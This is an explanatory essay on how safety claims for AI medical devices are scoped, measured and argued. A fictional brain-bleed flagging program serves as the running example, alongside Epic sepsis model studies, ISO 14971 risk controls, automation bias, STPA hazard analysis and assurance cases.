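Drawing the boundary in human terms creates a further problem. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that people divide the world by differences they can see, such as fog or rain, while a neural network responds to patterns in arrays of numbers. They cite an image recognition program that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Similarly, a scanner update that sharpens images slightly might disrupt the bleed-flagging software more than a blur that would worry any radiologist. Ryan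 and McDermid propose probing a model to find its real limits, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* calls for a tool that compares each patient's image with the device's training and test data before the device runs. If the image is an outlier, the doctor can skip the device or trust it less. The tool could catch images from unfamiliar equipment even if nobody had listed that equipment in advance. But it may not flag a scan that looks ordinary and contains a faint bleed, and it cannot detect that the radiologist is busy elsewhere.

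### Risk as an average over situations

The dependence on context can be written as a formula. Let s be a situation in which the device works, Q(s) the share of cases at a particular hospital that fall into it, and r(s) the risk in that situation. The overall risk is the weighted average:

R(Q) = Σ Q(s) r(s), summed over all situations s

For the bleed-flagging software, take the two types of scanner as the situations and the share of bleeds missed as a stand-in for the risk. That share was 3.9% (7 of 180) on standard scanners, which imaged 90% of the study's bleeds, and 15% (3 of 20) on mobile ones, so the average is:

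0.9 × 3.9% + 0.1 × 15% = 5%

A hospital with a large intensive care unit might scan half of its bleeds on mobile machines. Its average is:

0.5 × 3.9% + 0.5 × 15% = 9.4%

With 200 bleeds a year, this hospital should expect about 19 misses instead of 10, even though the device is the same. This is only a best estimate. The mobile figure is based on just 20 bleeds, so the true average miss rate could be from about 4% to 21%.

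Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a device was tested and the data it receives in use. The calculation above handles one form of it, a change in the mix Q. It doesn't help if r(s) changes, for example because a hospital lowers the radiation dose on its standard scanners and the images become noisier. It also doesn't help with situations the study never included, because there is no r(s) to put into the sum. Some such situations will always remain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and hospitals are not much simpler.

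The answer also depends on how the maker chooses the situations. If bleeds on mobile scanners are harder to detect only because the patients are sicker, a hospital that also uses mobile scanners for healthier patients would do better than 9.4%. The study can't show whether the patients or the scanners cause the difficulty.

### When bleeds are rare

A safety claim depends on how common the disease is, even if the software is equally accurate everywhere. The table shows the results for 10,000 scans as bleeds become rarer, with sensitivity fixed at 95% and specificity at 90%. The fourth column is the positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged scan contains a bleed.

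| Scans with a bleed | Bleeds flagged | False flags | Chance that a flag is right | Unflagged scans with a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 900 | 51% | 1 in 160 |
| 2% | 190 | 980 | 16% | 1 in 880 |
| 0.5% | about 48 | 995 | 5% | 1 in 3,600 |

Bleeds are 20 times rarer in the last row than in the first, but the number of flags falls by less than half. A radiologist in the third hospital opens about 21 false flags for every real one, which may well cause alarm fatigue. If radiologists left one flag in five for later, the software would bring forward only 76% of bleeds instead of 95%.

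At the first hospital, half of the flags are right, so staff have good reason to trust the software. But an unflagged scan there is about 22 times as likely to contain a bleed as one at the third hospital, so the tired doctor's mistake is most dangerous at the hospital where the software seems most reliable.

Published figures can mislead buyers for the same reason. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) tested software on scans from a specialist emergency centre, and 62.7% of the patients had a bleed. The researchers warn that this may have inflated the positive predictive value. At that frequency, 94% of the fictional software's flags would be right, compared with 16% at a hospital where 2% of scans show a bleed.

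A maker's statement of intended use may not give the buyer the frequency of the disease. *How AI should be used in radiology* checked the statements of commercial products for six other items: the medical indication, part of the body, patients, users, environment and operating principle.

### The Epic sepsis model

When the frequency of disease changes in real hospitals, accuracy changes too. The sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, is a good example because many researchers have tested it. The model regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a high score triggers an alert.

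Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients and published the results in 2021. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) recounts that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, which means it would score a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

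Epic had reported better results, partly because it labelled cases differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise, but that its analysis was not wrong. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

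Those results are for the first version of the software, which more than 100 organisations were still using in 2025. The second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital retrain the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites.

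Even after retraining, the model performed very differently across sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. When each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of alerts were correct at Michigan and 26% at Oregon Health & Science University.

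Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive at the emergency department than sepsis that develops during a long hospital stay. Hospitals with very sick patients therefore tend to have more sepsis and a less accurate model. In Oregon, 6.4% of the patients analysed had sepsis and the specificity was 88%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the figures were 1.8% and 96%. Adjusting Oregon's results only for MetroHealth's lower rate of sepsis would have predicted that about 8% of MetroHealth's alerts would be right, but 20% were. The prevalence calculation is therefore a good first estimate, but it doesn't replace measuring the model's performance at each hospital.

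Dutta and colleagues found similar variation within one organisation, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The second version's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They also checked the same model against three established definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, between 2,366 and 5,832 of the same 198,494 encounters counted as sepsis, and the overall AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

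Epic's sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65 in a recent meta-analysis, below the company's own figures, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic fairly objected that most of the studies tested its first-generation models.

Some models perform well outside the health system that developed them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, on 205,005 encounters in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Epic's model does best in emergency departments, so this result doesn't show that Sepsis Watch would do as well in intensive care.

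### What the maker can measure and what only the hospital can

The sepsis studies show several ways in which one context can differ from another. The table applies them to the bleed-flagging software.

| What differs | Example | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | More people with earlier brain surgery | The maker, by testing at varied hospitals |
| Equipment | More mobile scanners | The maker, for any model it can get scans from |
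| Disease frequency | Bleeds in 0.5% of scans instead of 2% | The hospital |
| Labelling practice | Local radiologists count tiny bleeds that others ignore | The maker in part, by having several experts label the same scans |
| Workflow | One radiologist covers three hospitals at night | The hospital |
| User skill | Junior doctors act on the flags | The maker in part, through trials with users |

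Roughly speaking, the maker can measure r(s) for many situations before release, and the hospital has to supply Q(s). The main exception is workflow, where both can be measured only at the hospital.

Real software for detecting brain bleeds seems to perform fairly well on average. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), a meta-analysis, puts both sensitivity and specificity at about 95%, with almost identical results on private and public collections of scans. This is evidence that such software can stay accurate outside the setting where it was developed. But results can still vary between hospitals when the average across studies is steady, just as the overall figure of 5% hides the 15% on mobile scanners.

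Many researchers also never look for the variation. In another meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), only 27.6% of the studies included controlled external validation, meaning a test on data from outside the development setting. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (2026) used 2,960 scans from a single scanner model and acknowledges that its results may therefore overstate how well the software would work elsewhere.

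### Systems that accept any question

A maker can list scanner types, but nobody can list everything that people might ask a chatbot. Level 5 vehicles, which can drive themselves anywhere, pose a similar problem. The international standard for describing operational design domains is mainly for levels 3 and 4 and treats the level 5 domain as unlimited, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending these domains to general AI systems, starting with a taxonomy that includes the field of application. Such a taxonomy can organise only the uses that somebody has thought of, so the rest would still have to be discovered.

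Hospitals can discover some unanticipated uses from their logs. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) examines a language model that searches and summarises patient records. Its classification scheme sorts each use after the fact into clinical care, research, administration, quality and safety, education or "not inferable". One rule classifies legal guardianship reviews as administration, and few makers would have included such reviews in a statement of intended use. Part of Q stays unknown even with the logs, because the purpose of some uses is "not inferable".

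Developers can narrow a device's intended use until it is specific enough to test. Armoundas and Singh (2026), in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, recommend that developers define the setting, use and patients, then test the device at each site with local data. They also warn of "human drift", in which people gradually use a device in new ways, and note that a disclaimer doesn't determine whether a product is a medical device.

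Software intended for a narrow use still needs broad enough medical knowledge to recognise an emergency outside that use. Suppose a maker limits a headache chatbot to adults with diagnosed migraine. A user with migraine types that this is the worst headache of her life and that it came on within seconds. Her message seems to be within scope, but these can be signs of a brain bleed. A chatbot designed only for migraine may give her migraine advice, and if it just refuses to answer, she may stay at home.

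The other response is to test general competence, as the FDA considers in its discussion paper on generative AI. This fits how people use such products, but the examiner chooses the mix of test questions, Q. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 1% of routine questions and 20% of questions about drug interactions. If 5% of the test questions concern interactions, it answers about 2% of the test dangerously. Among elderly patients who take many drugs, interactions might make up 30% of the questions, and the rate would be 6.7%. A high score on a broad test is therefore weak evidence of safety for such a group unless the maker reports results for each category separately.

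Restricting what a product acts on and testing it broadly work better together. The maker can limit which drugs the product may recommend, for example, and still test it on the much wider range of things people will ask.

### Can a claim be too specific?

A safety claim can be true but useless if the maker ties it too closely to the context in which the device was tested. "The software caught 95% of the bleeds in these 10,000 scans" is certainly true, but a hospital wants to know how the software will perform on its own scans. A claim about "any hospital identical to those in the study" is also useless, because no other hospital is identical to them.

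Specific claims also need more data. If the maker divides its 200 bleeds by two scanner types, three age groups and four kinds of bleed, each of the 24 groups has only about eight. Detecting all eight would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 30%, so the estimate for each group would be much less reliable than the one for all 200 bleeds.

A condition belongs in the safety claim only if it changes the risk and the buyer can check it. Hawkins similarly recommends starting with a coarse description for vehicles and adding detail where it affects how the vehicle performs. *SMART* (2026), a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example of a claim that is specific but still useful. The example is a model that predicts flare-ups of COPD, a chronic lung disease, in outpatients aged 40 or older who have a confirmed diagnosis and at least 12 months of records. A clinic can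 check all these conditions before using the model.

A maker can also choose a claim that doesn't depend on the mix. If the risk is at most c in every situation, the weighted average is at most c for any Q. For the bleed-flagging software, c is the worse of the two estimates, so the maker would have to advertise a miss rate of 15% instead of 5%, and it would need many more mobile scans to be confident of even that figure. The claim would be much less impressive, but it would hold for any mix of those two scanner types, provided the miss rate on each stays the same.

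Local testing can't replace the maker's figures, particularly in small hospitals. A hospital that scans 1,000 heads a year, with bleeds in 2% of them, sees 20 bleeds a year and would need ten years to repeat the maker's study. But within weeks it can count how many of its head scans come from mobile machines and apply the maker's miss rates to that mix. This requires the maker to publish a miss rate for each type of scanner and the number of bleeds each rate is based on.

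## How are risks reduced, and how is it known that the reduction worked?

Once a maker knows where its device goes wrong, it has to decide how to respond. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, sets out a process for this but lets the maker set most of the numerical limits.

### The bleed-flagging software goes through ISO 14971

The maker starts with a plan that includes a limit on the risk it will accept. Suppose the limit is one patient seriously harmed by a late reading per 10,000 scans.

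Next, the maker lists the hazards and traces how each could lead to harm. If the software fails to flag a scan that shows a bleed, flagged scans move ahead of it in the queue, the radiologist reads it late, and the bleed has grown by then. The maker does the same for a flag on the wrong patient's scan and for a doctor who takes the absence of a flag as an all-clear.

The maker then estimates each risk. The software misses 10 bleeds in 10,000 scans. Suppose the maker's medical advisers think the resulting delay will seriously harm one in five of those patients. The estimate is then 2 patients per 10,000 scans, twice the limit, so the maker has to add a control.

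It chooses a reminder that appears when an unflagged scan has waited 30 minutes, and the advisers expect this to halve the harm. The standard also requires checking whether a control brings new risks. The software leaves 8,830 scans unflagged. If a fifth of them wait more than 30 minutes, radiologists will get 1,766 reminders, of which about two concern a missed bleed. The others interrupt radiologists who may be reading a flagged scan.

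If the maker judges that acceptable, the residual risk is 1 in 10,000, which equals the limit. If the risk had stayed above the limit and the maker had no practicable way to lower it, the maker could still have argued that the benefits outweigh it. Finally, the maker weighs all the residual risks together against the benefits and keeps collecting information after release in case an estimate was wrong.

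The study measured only one figure in this calculation, the ten missed bleeds. The "one in five" and the halving are expert guesses, and the manufacturer chose its own limit. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* (Luxardo, Tase and colleagues, 2026) points out that because manufacturers set their own criteria, similar devices end up with different processes and performance.

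### Which control to try first

Under ISO 14971, the maker should consider risk controls in order of priority: a safer design first, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and only then information and training for users. A safer design doesn't depend on somebody reading a warning, remembering it and having time to act on it.

ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of the guide ISO/TS 24971-2, gives examples of risk controls for machine learning. It classifies input fields that accept only realistic data as safer design, and alarms and human oversight as protective measures. The table sorts the bleed-flagging software's controls the same way.

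| Control | Place in the order | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse scans of children | Safer design | The software misses a bleed in an adult |
| Withhold the result when uncertain | Protective measure | The software is confident and wrong |
| Remind staff about scans that wait too long | Protective measure | Staff dismiss the reminder |
| Have a radiologist read every scan | Protective measure | The radiologist misses the bleed too |
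| Display "no flag does not mean no bleed" | Information | Staff stop noticing the message |
| Train staff in the software's limits | Training | New staff arrive, others forget |

Withholding uncertain results fits best as a protective measure, because the model still makes an unreliable judgement and a separate check stops it from reaching the user. ISO does not include it among its examples. Withholding results also adds work. Suppose the software withholds its result on 500 scans, including 6 of the 10 bleeds it would have missed. That leaves 4 silent misses, but somebody has to read the 500 extra scans promptly for the 6 patients to benefit.

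Clinician review is an odd fit among the protective measures. A guard over a blade protects a tired operator as well as an alert one, but a radiologist's review depends on attention, much as a warning does. A maker therefore can't infer how much review lowers the risk from its place in the order of risk controls.

### What the 2026 guidance adds for machine learning

The final draft went to a vote in February 2026, and BSI, the British standards body, now sells the published edition. The document explains how to meet the existing requirements of ISO 14971 when a device contains a trained model, and it adds no new ones.

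ISO advises makers to set the performance that a device must reach before they develop it, because otherwise the test results could influence the target. If a maker measures a sensitivity of 95% and then sets 95% as the target, the device is certain to pass, so passing doesn't show that it performs well enough. If safety depends on retraining the model, the plan should also state what would trigger retraining. The plan may include a way to restore the previous version, which the maker can rehearse in a simulation.

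The guidance also lets a maker restrict the intended use when a model works less well for some patients. If a larger study confirmed that the bleed-flagging software misses 15% of bleeds on mobile scanners, its maker could exclude those scanners. That would make the safety claim easier to defend, but patients too ill to be moved to a fixed scanner would lose any benefit from the software.

When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, which ISO expects for some machine learning risks, the maker should judge the risk by severity alone. This is cautious, but it means the maker can't use the rating to show that a control made the harm less likely. A late reading can kill, for example, so its risk gets the highest rating however rarely it happens, even after a control makes late readings less frequent.

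ISO also asks makers to include silent failures (those the device does not report to the user, such as a missed bleed) in the overall residual risk.

ISO offers no guidance specific to machine learning on how to judge a single residual risk once the controls are in place, and refers makers to its general guide. Luxardo and colleagues found "limited explicit guidance" on evaluating residual risk in the wider literature, after screening 5,943 search results and keeping eleven papers and one regulatory document, ISO 14971. They suggest structured methods such as multicriteria decision analysis, in which people score and weight each benefit and harm. This shows how the judgement was made, but two makers with identical data could still reach opposite conclusions by choosing different weights.

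The guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. Their makers can still use ISO 14971, but *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) argues that its usual sequence suits such products badly. The sequence begins with a fixed intended use, which a user can depart from with a single request. For example, a tool meant to look for lung cancer on X-rays might answer a request to rule out a lung abscess. The paper also warns that fine-tuning a model to correct one fault can introduce new hazards. It proposes that makers work backwards from the users, hazards and tasks that emerge to a defensible statement of what the product is for. This seems sensible, but it makes the list of hazards depend even more on what the maker happens to try.

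### Checking that a control exists and checking that it helps

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that they have implemented each risk control and, separately, that it is effective. Luxardo and colleagues describe this verification as part of a quality system that manufacturers already know well, which is fair for implementation but too optimistic for effectiveness.

To test the reminder, a tester puts an unflagged scan in a test queue and checks whether the reminder appears after 30 minutes. This tests only one version on one server, so concluding that the reminder will work in every hospital is still an inference. But it is a fairly safe inference, and a software engineer can easily strengthen it with more tests.

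To conclude that the reminder lowers harm, the maker has to show four things that a test queue can't: that radiologists open the scan sooner because of the reminder, that the earlier reading leads to earlier treatment, that the treatment helps, and that no sicker patient waits longer as a result.

ISO suggests several ways to check effectiveness, including simulated use with synthetic data and usability studies that test whether people can intervene when they should. A usability study can show that a radiologist is able to act on a reminder, but not that a radiologist covering three hospitals overnight will do so.

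Another of ISO's suggestions shows how a control can pass a check without reducing risk. To test for demographic bias, the maker submits a patient's record, changes the age or gender, resubmits it, and compares the two diagnoses. This can work for a model that uses records, but the bleed-flagging software analyzes images, and changing the age in the file does not change the brain scan. The software would pass even if it missed far more bleeds in old patients than in young ones.

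### When the radiologist misses the same bleeds

Clinician review is probably the control that makers of AI-enabled devices rely on most, and it is easy to confirm that a hospital has it. How much it reduces risk depends on how often clinicians catch the device's errors, which hardly anybody measures.

The bleed-flagging software misses 5% of bleeds. Suppose that a radiologist working alone misses 10%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the share that both miss is:

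0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

That is one of the study's 200 bleeds. But some bleeds are faint, and a faint bleed is hard for everyone. If the radiologist misses 40% of the bleeds that the software passed over, the share is:

0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

Now the radiologist misses 4 of the 10 bleeds that the software missed, instead of 1. The radiologist's overall record doesn't show the difference, because those 4 and the 16 missed among the 190 bleeds the software found still add up to 20 in 200, or 10%.

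The 10% is realistic. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared commercial software with the original radiology reports on 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. The software missed 12.4% of the bleeds and the reports missed 10.9%. The researchers had an expert check only the scans on which the two disagreed, so they could not count the bleeds that both missed, which are the cases that matter here.

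Three more recent studies allow a rough count. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 3,902 emergency head scans in Stockholm. The table uses results from the best product, made by Aidoc, and from the first radiologist to read each scan, usually a trainee. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared software from the same company with trainee radiologists in Geneva. Radiologists in both cities worked without seeing the software's results. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) studied radiologists at 67 Moscow hospitals who could see the software's results. The last column gives the number of hemorrhages that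 both the software and the radiologist would miss if their errors were independent.

| City | Bleeds | Missed by software | Missed by radiologist | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 176 | 17 | 24 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Geneva | 331 | 53 | 12 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Moscow | 1,101 | 45 | 12 | 0 | 0.5 |

In Stockholm and Geneva, the radiologists and the software missed the same bleeds about three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Chance would produce so large an overlap less than one time in a hundred. The Stockholm radiologists missed 14% of all bleeds but 41% of those the software missed. Because the software missed only 17 bleeds there, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 67%. The Geneva radiologists missed 4% of all bleeds and 11% of those the software missed. Many of the bleeds that the radiologists or the software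 missed were thin ones along the folds of membrane inside the skull or small ones on the brain's surface.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues call the Moscow result complete complementarity, because the radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the software missed, and the software flagged all 12 that the radiologists missed. But even if their errors were independent, there would most likely have been no bleeds that both missed, so the result is only weak evidence that they complement each other more than chance would predict. The experts who decided which scans showed a bleed could see both the software's result and the radiologist's report, and may have been less inclined to disagree when both were negative. In Stockholm, nobody re-examined a scan unless at least one of two radiologists and three programs had reported a bleed. The true number of bleeds missed by both radiologists and software may therefore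 be higher in each city.

These studies are also good evidence that review by radiologists helps. Radiologists caught 10 of the software's 17 misses in Stockholm, 47 of 53 in Geneva and all 45 in Moscow. The software can also help radiologists. Järlevi and colleagues calculate that adding it to the first reader would raise sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0%, assuming the radiologist accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one.

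Real radiologists do not quite manage that. The 12 bleeds that they missed in Moscow all had a correct flag, which they were free to consult or ignore. For the bleed-flagging software, let q be the share of unflagged bleeds that the radiologist misses, and r the share of flagged ones. The share that the hospital misses altogether is:

0.05q + 0.95r

When q is 40% and r is zero, this equals the 2% from before. If the radiologist also overlooks one in twenty correctly flagged bleeds, it rises to 6.75%. Such oversights would not be surprising, since five out of six flags are false.

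False flags also slow radiologists down. In one study covered by *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, they lengthened the median reading by 1 minute and 14 seconds. At that rate, the fictional software's 980 false flags would add about 20 hours of reading time for every 10,000 scans.

### What advice does to the person checking it

The 40% applies to a radiologist who hasn't seen the software's result. Seeing that result may make the radiologist do worse because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

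An early experiment used AI Clinician, the experimental system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a blood-pressure drug for 16 patients each, on a computer. For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with the factors behind it.

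Seeing the AI's dose moved the average fluid prescription by 90 millilitres an hour compared with no advice. When an explanation was added, the shift was 85, so the explanation made no real difference. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the advice. There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the experiment shows that the AI influenced prescriptions but not whether it caused harm. Still, a maker that lists "explains its output" as a risk control may be relying on something that has little effect, and asking users whether they like the explanations may not reveal this.

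The harm from wrong advice can be measured when there is a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

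This was a deliberately harsh test, with no real product and a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people interpreting X-rays, found smaller effects. After participants saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

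If an AI is right nine times in ten, these figures imply an average gain of more than 11 points, so its advice is well worth having. But a hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the software's mistakes needs them most when the software is wrong, which is when its advice makes them less accurate. Suppose a radiologist would normally miss 40% of the bleeds that the software misses, but misses 60% of them when influenced by the absence of a flag. The software and the radiologist then both miss 6 of the 200 bleeds instead of 4. The software may still do more good than harm, but the residual risk is 50% higher than the maker states in its file.

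A manufacturer could measure how much the absence of a flag sways people by adapting the design of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). In that study, nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without software, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained a false alarm. The manufacturer would instead use scans with bleeds that the software missed, though people might behave differently when they don't know they are in an experiment.

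Measuring it in ordinary work takes far more data. To know the 40% to within ten percentage points, the maker needs about 92 bleeds that the software missed. If the software misses one bleed in twenty, collecting that many takes about 1,840 bleeds, or about 92,000 scans. An independent reader also has to re-read enough of the scans that both called normal to find bleeds that both missed.

### Can the checker lose the skill to check?

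Clinicians who work with AI for years may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of doctors who had begun to use such software. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

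The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better on their own than trainees who learned without it, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), a Norwegian trial of these effects, describes the evidence as still scarce.

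Loss of skill is therefore a plausible hazard whose size nobody knows. A maker that measures the radiologist's 10% before a hospital installs the bleed-flagging software can't assume that it will be the same five years later. ISO lists instructions for maintaining users' skills among its examples of information for safety, the last resort in the order of controls.

### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

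Manufacturers can only control hazards they have identified. One common way to find hazards is to ask how each component might fail. This works well for a pump with a valve that can stick, but less well when every component does its job and the harm comes from how they interact. For example, a radiologist may reasonably trust software that is fairly accurate and so accept one of its errors.

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for such cases. It treats safety as a matter of control, in which people and machines act on one another and rely on feedback to know what is going on. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. The model was running in the background at a hospital, and doctors were not yet acting on it. The analysis of its future clinical use had four steps:

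1. State the losses to prevent, such as a baby's death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard was that the physician diagnoses sepsis too late.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. The physician orders blood tests from the laboratory, and diagnoses and treats the baby. The model sends alarms to the physician.
3. Ask of each action what happens if it is missing, unnecessary, too early or too late. This gave twelve unsafe actions, including a late alarm and a blood test that the physician never orders.
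4. Work out why each might happen. A physician might hear no alarm, conclude that the risk is low, and wait.

A test of the model alone would not reveal the last example. The baby could get antibiotics too late even if the model met its accuracy target and the physician was competent. The diagram also changes with hospital policy. If physicians must act on the alarm, the model moves above them, because it controls what they do.

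Rismani and colleagues analysed the model's development in the same way. They found that the training data might include measurements that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. A model trained on these could score well by detecting that suspicion, but fail at its real task of warning before anyone suspects sepsis.

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) used STPA on software that helps doctors to diagnose. They argue that ISO 14971 concentrates on risks that lead directly to harm and does not fully capture risks such as misplaced trust. This is a little harsh, since the standard requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse, which includes a doctor's over-reliance. But STPA gives makers a method for finding such misuse, which the standard does not.

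STPA does not give probabilities. Fault tree analysis, an older method, starts from a failure, traces back the combinations of events that could cause it, and can attach a probability to each. Both methods are used in medicine. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) found eleven studies that used fault trees and six that used STPA.

### Why no method can show that the list is complete

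An STPA team can show that it asked all its questions about every action in its diagram, but not that the diagram contains everything that matters. In the sepsis study, Rismani and colleagues left the nurse and the parents out of the clinical diagram for simplicity. The diagram therefore couldn't represent a nurse who silences an alarm, or a parent who notices that something is wrong and is ignored. The researchers acknowledge that their list of causes is not exhaustive and that the result depends on the analyst's values and assumptions.

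Hagiwara and colleagues drew a different boundary, leaving out poor data and algorithm failures to concentrate on the doctor and the software. One of their five main hazards is algorithm aversion, in which a doctor rejects correct advice. Two careful teams using the same method on similar products can thus produce different lists of hazards, each reasonable for the diagram it was based on.

Having more analysts helps find hazards, and Rismani and colleagues recommend comparing lists from several people with different backgrounds. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards were missed. If one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 12 on both lists, the second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 25 in total. The two teams found 23 between them, so about two are missing.

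This estimate assumes that the teams miss hazards independently, the same assumption that failed for the software and the radiologists. Some hazards are hard for everyone to imagine, and engineers with the same training will overlook the same ones. The number of missing hazards is therefore probably higher than two, but the lists can't show how much higher. Testing has the same limit, because a tester has to think of a situation before simulating it. Use in hospitals can reveal a hazard that nobody imagined, but a year without incidents doesn't show that no hazards remain.

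ISO accepts that unforeseen failures can always occur, even in devices whose makers follow best practice. This is a reason to prefer controls that can also catch failures no one has listed. The reminder protects only against a long wait, while a radiologist who reads every scan may also notice a tumour, an image from the wrong patient, or a fault that no analyst wrote down. This wider protection has some value even if the radiologist misses four of the ten bleeds that the software missed, and a maker that compares controls only by their effect on listed hazards will undervalue it.

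## How does an assurance case argue that a device is acceptably safe?

The maker of the bleed-flagging software now has a study of 10,000 scans, a list of hazards, a reminder for scans that wait too long, and several expert guesses. It still has to explain why these show that the device is safe enough. An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument for that conclusion. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a British defence standard that requires the argument to show that a system is acceptably safe for one stated use in one stated setting. An assurance case therefore supports only the weak claim.

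The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil companies followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the high-rise housing industry after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company explains how it meets that goal. This suits a fast-changing technology because detailed rules soon go out of date.

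### A short case for the bleed-flagging software

The argument starts from a claim, a statement that is either true or false. The context defines the claim's terms and where it applies. A strategy explains how the maker will break the claim into sub-claims, which the maker keeps dividing until evidence can support each one directly. Assumptions are statements the maker relies on without proving. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends building the argument in this order, using a six-step method by Tim Kelly.

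For the bleed-flagging software, a short case might look like this:

- Claim 1: The software is acceptably safe for sorting the emergency head CTs of adults.
- Context: A radiologist reads every scan. "Acceptably safe" means that every significant risk is within its limit and that the benefits outweigh the risks that remain.
- Strategy: Argue over each hazard on the maker's list.
- Claim 2: Missed bleeds lead to serious harm in at most 1 patient per 10,000 scans.
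  - Claim 2a: The software misses at most 10 bleeds per 10,000 scans. Evidence: the study, in which it missed 10.
  - Claim 2b: The delay seriously harms at most one in five of these patients. Evidence: the medical advisers' written opinion.
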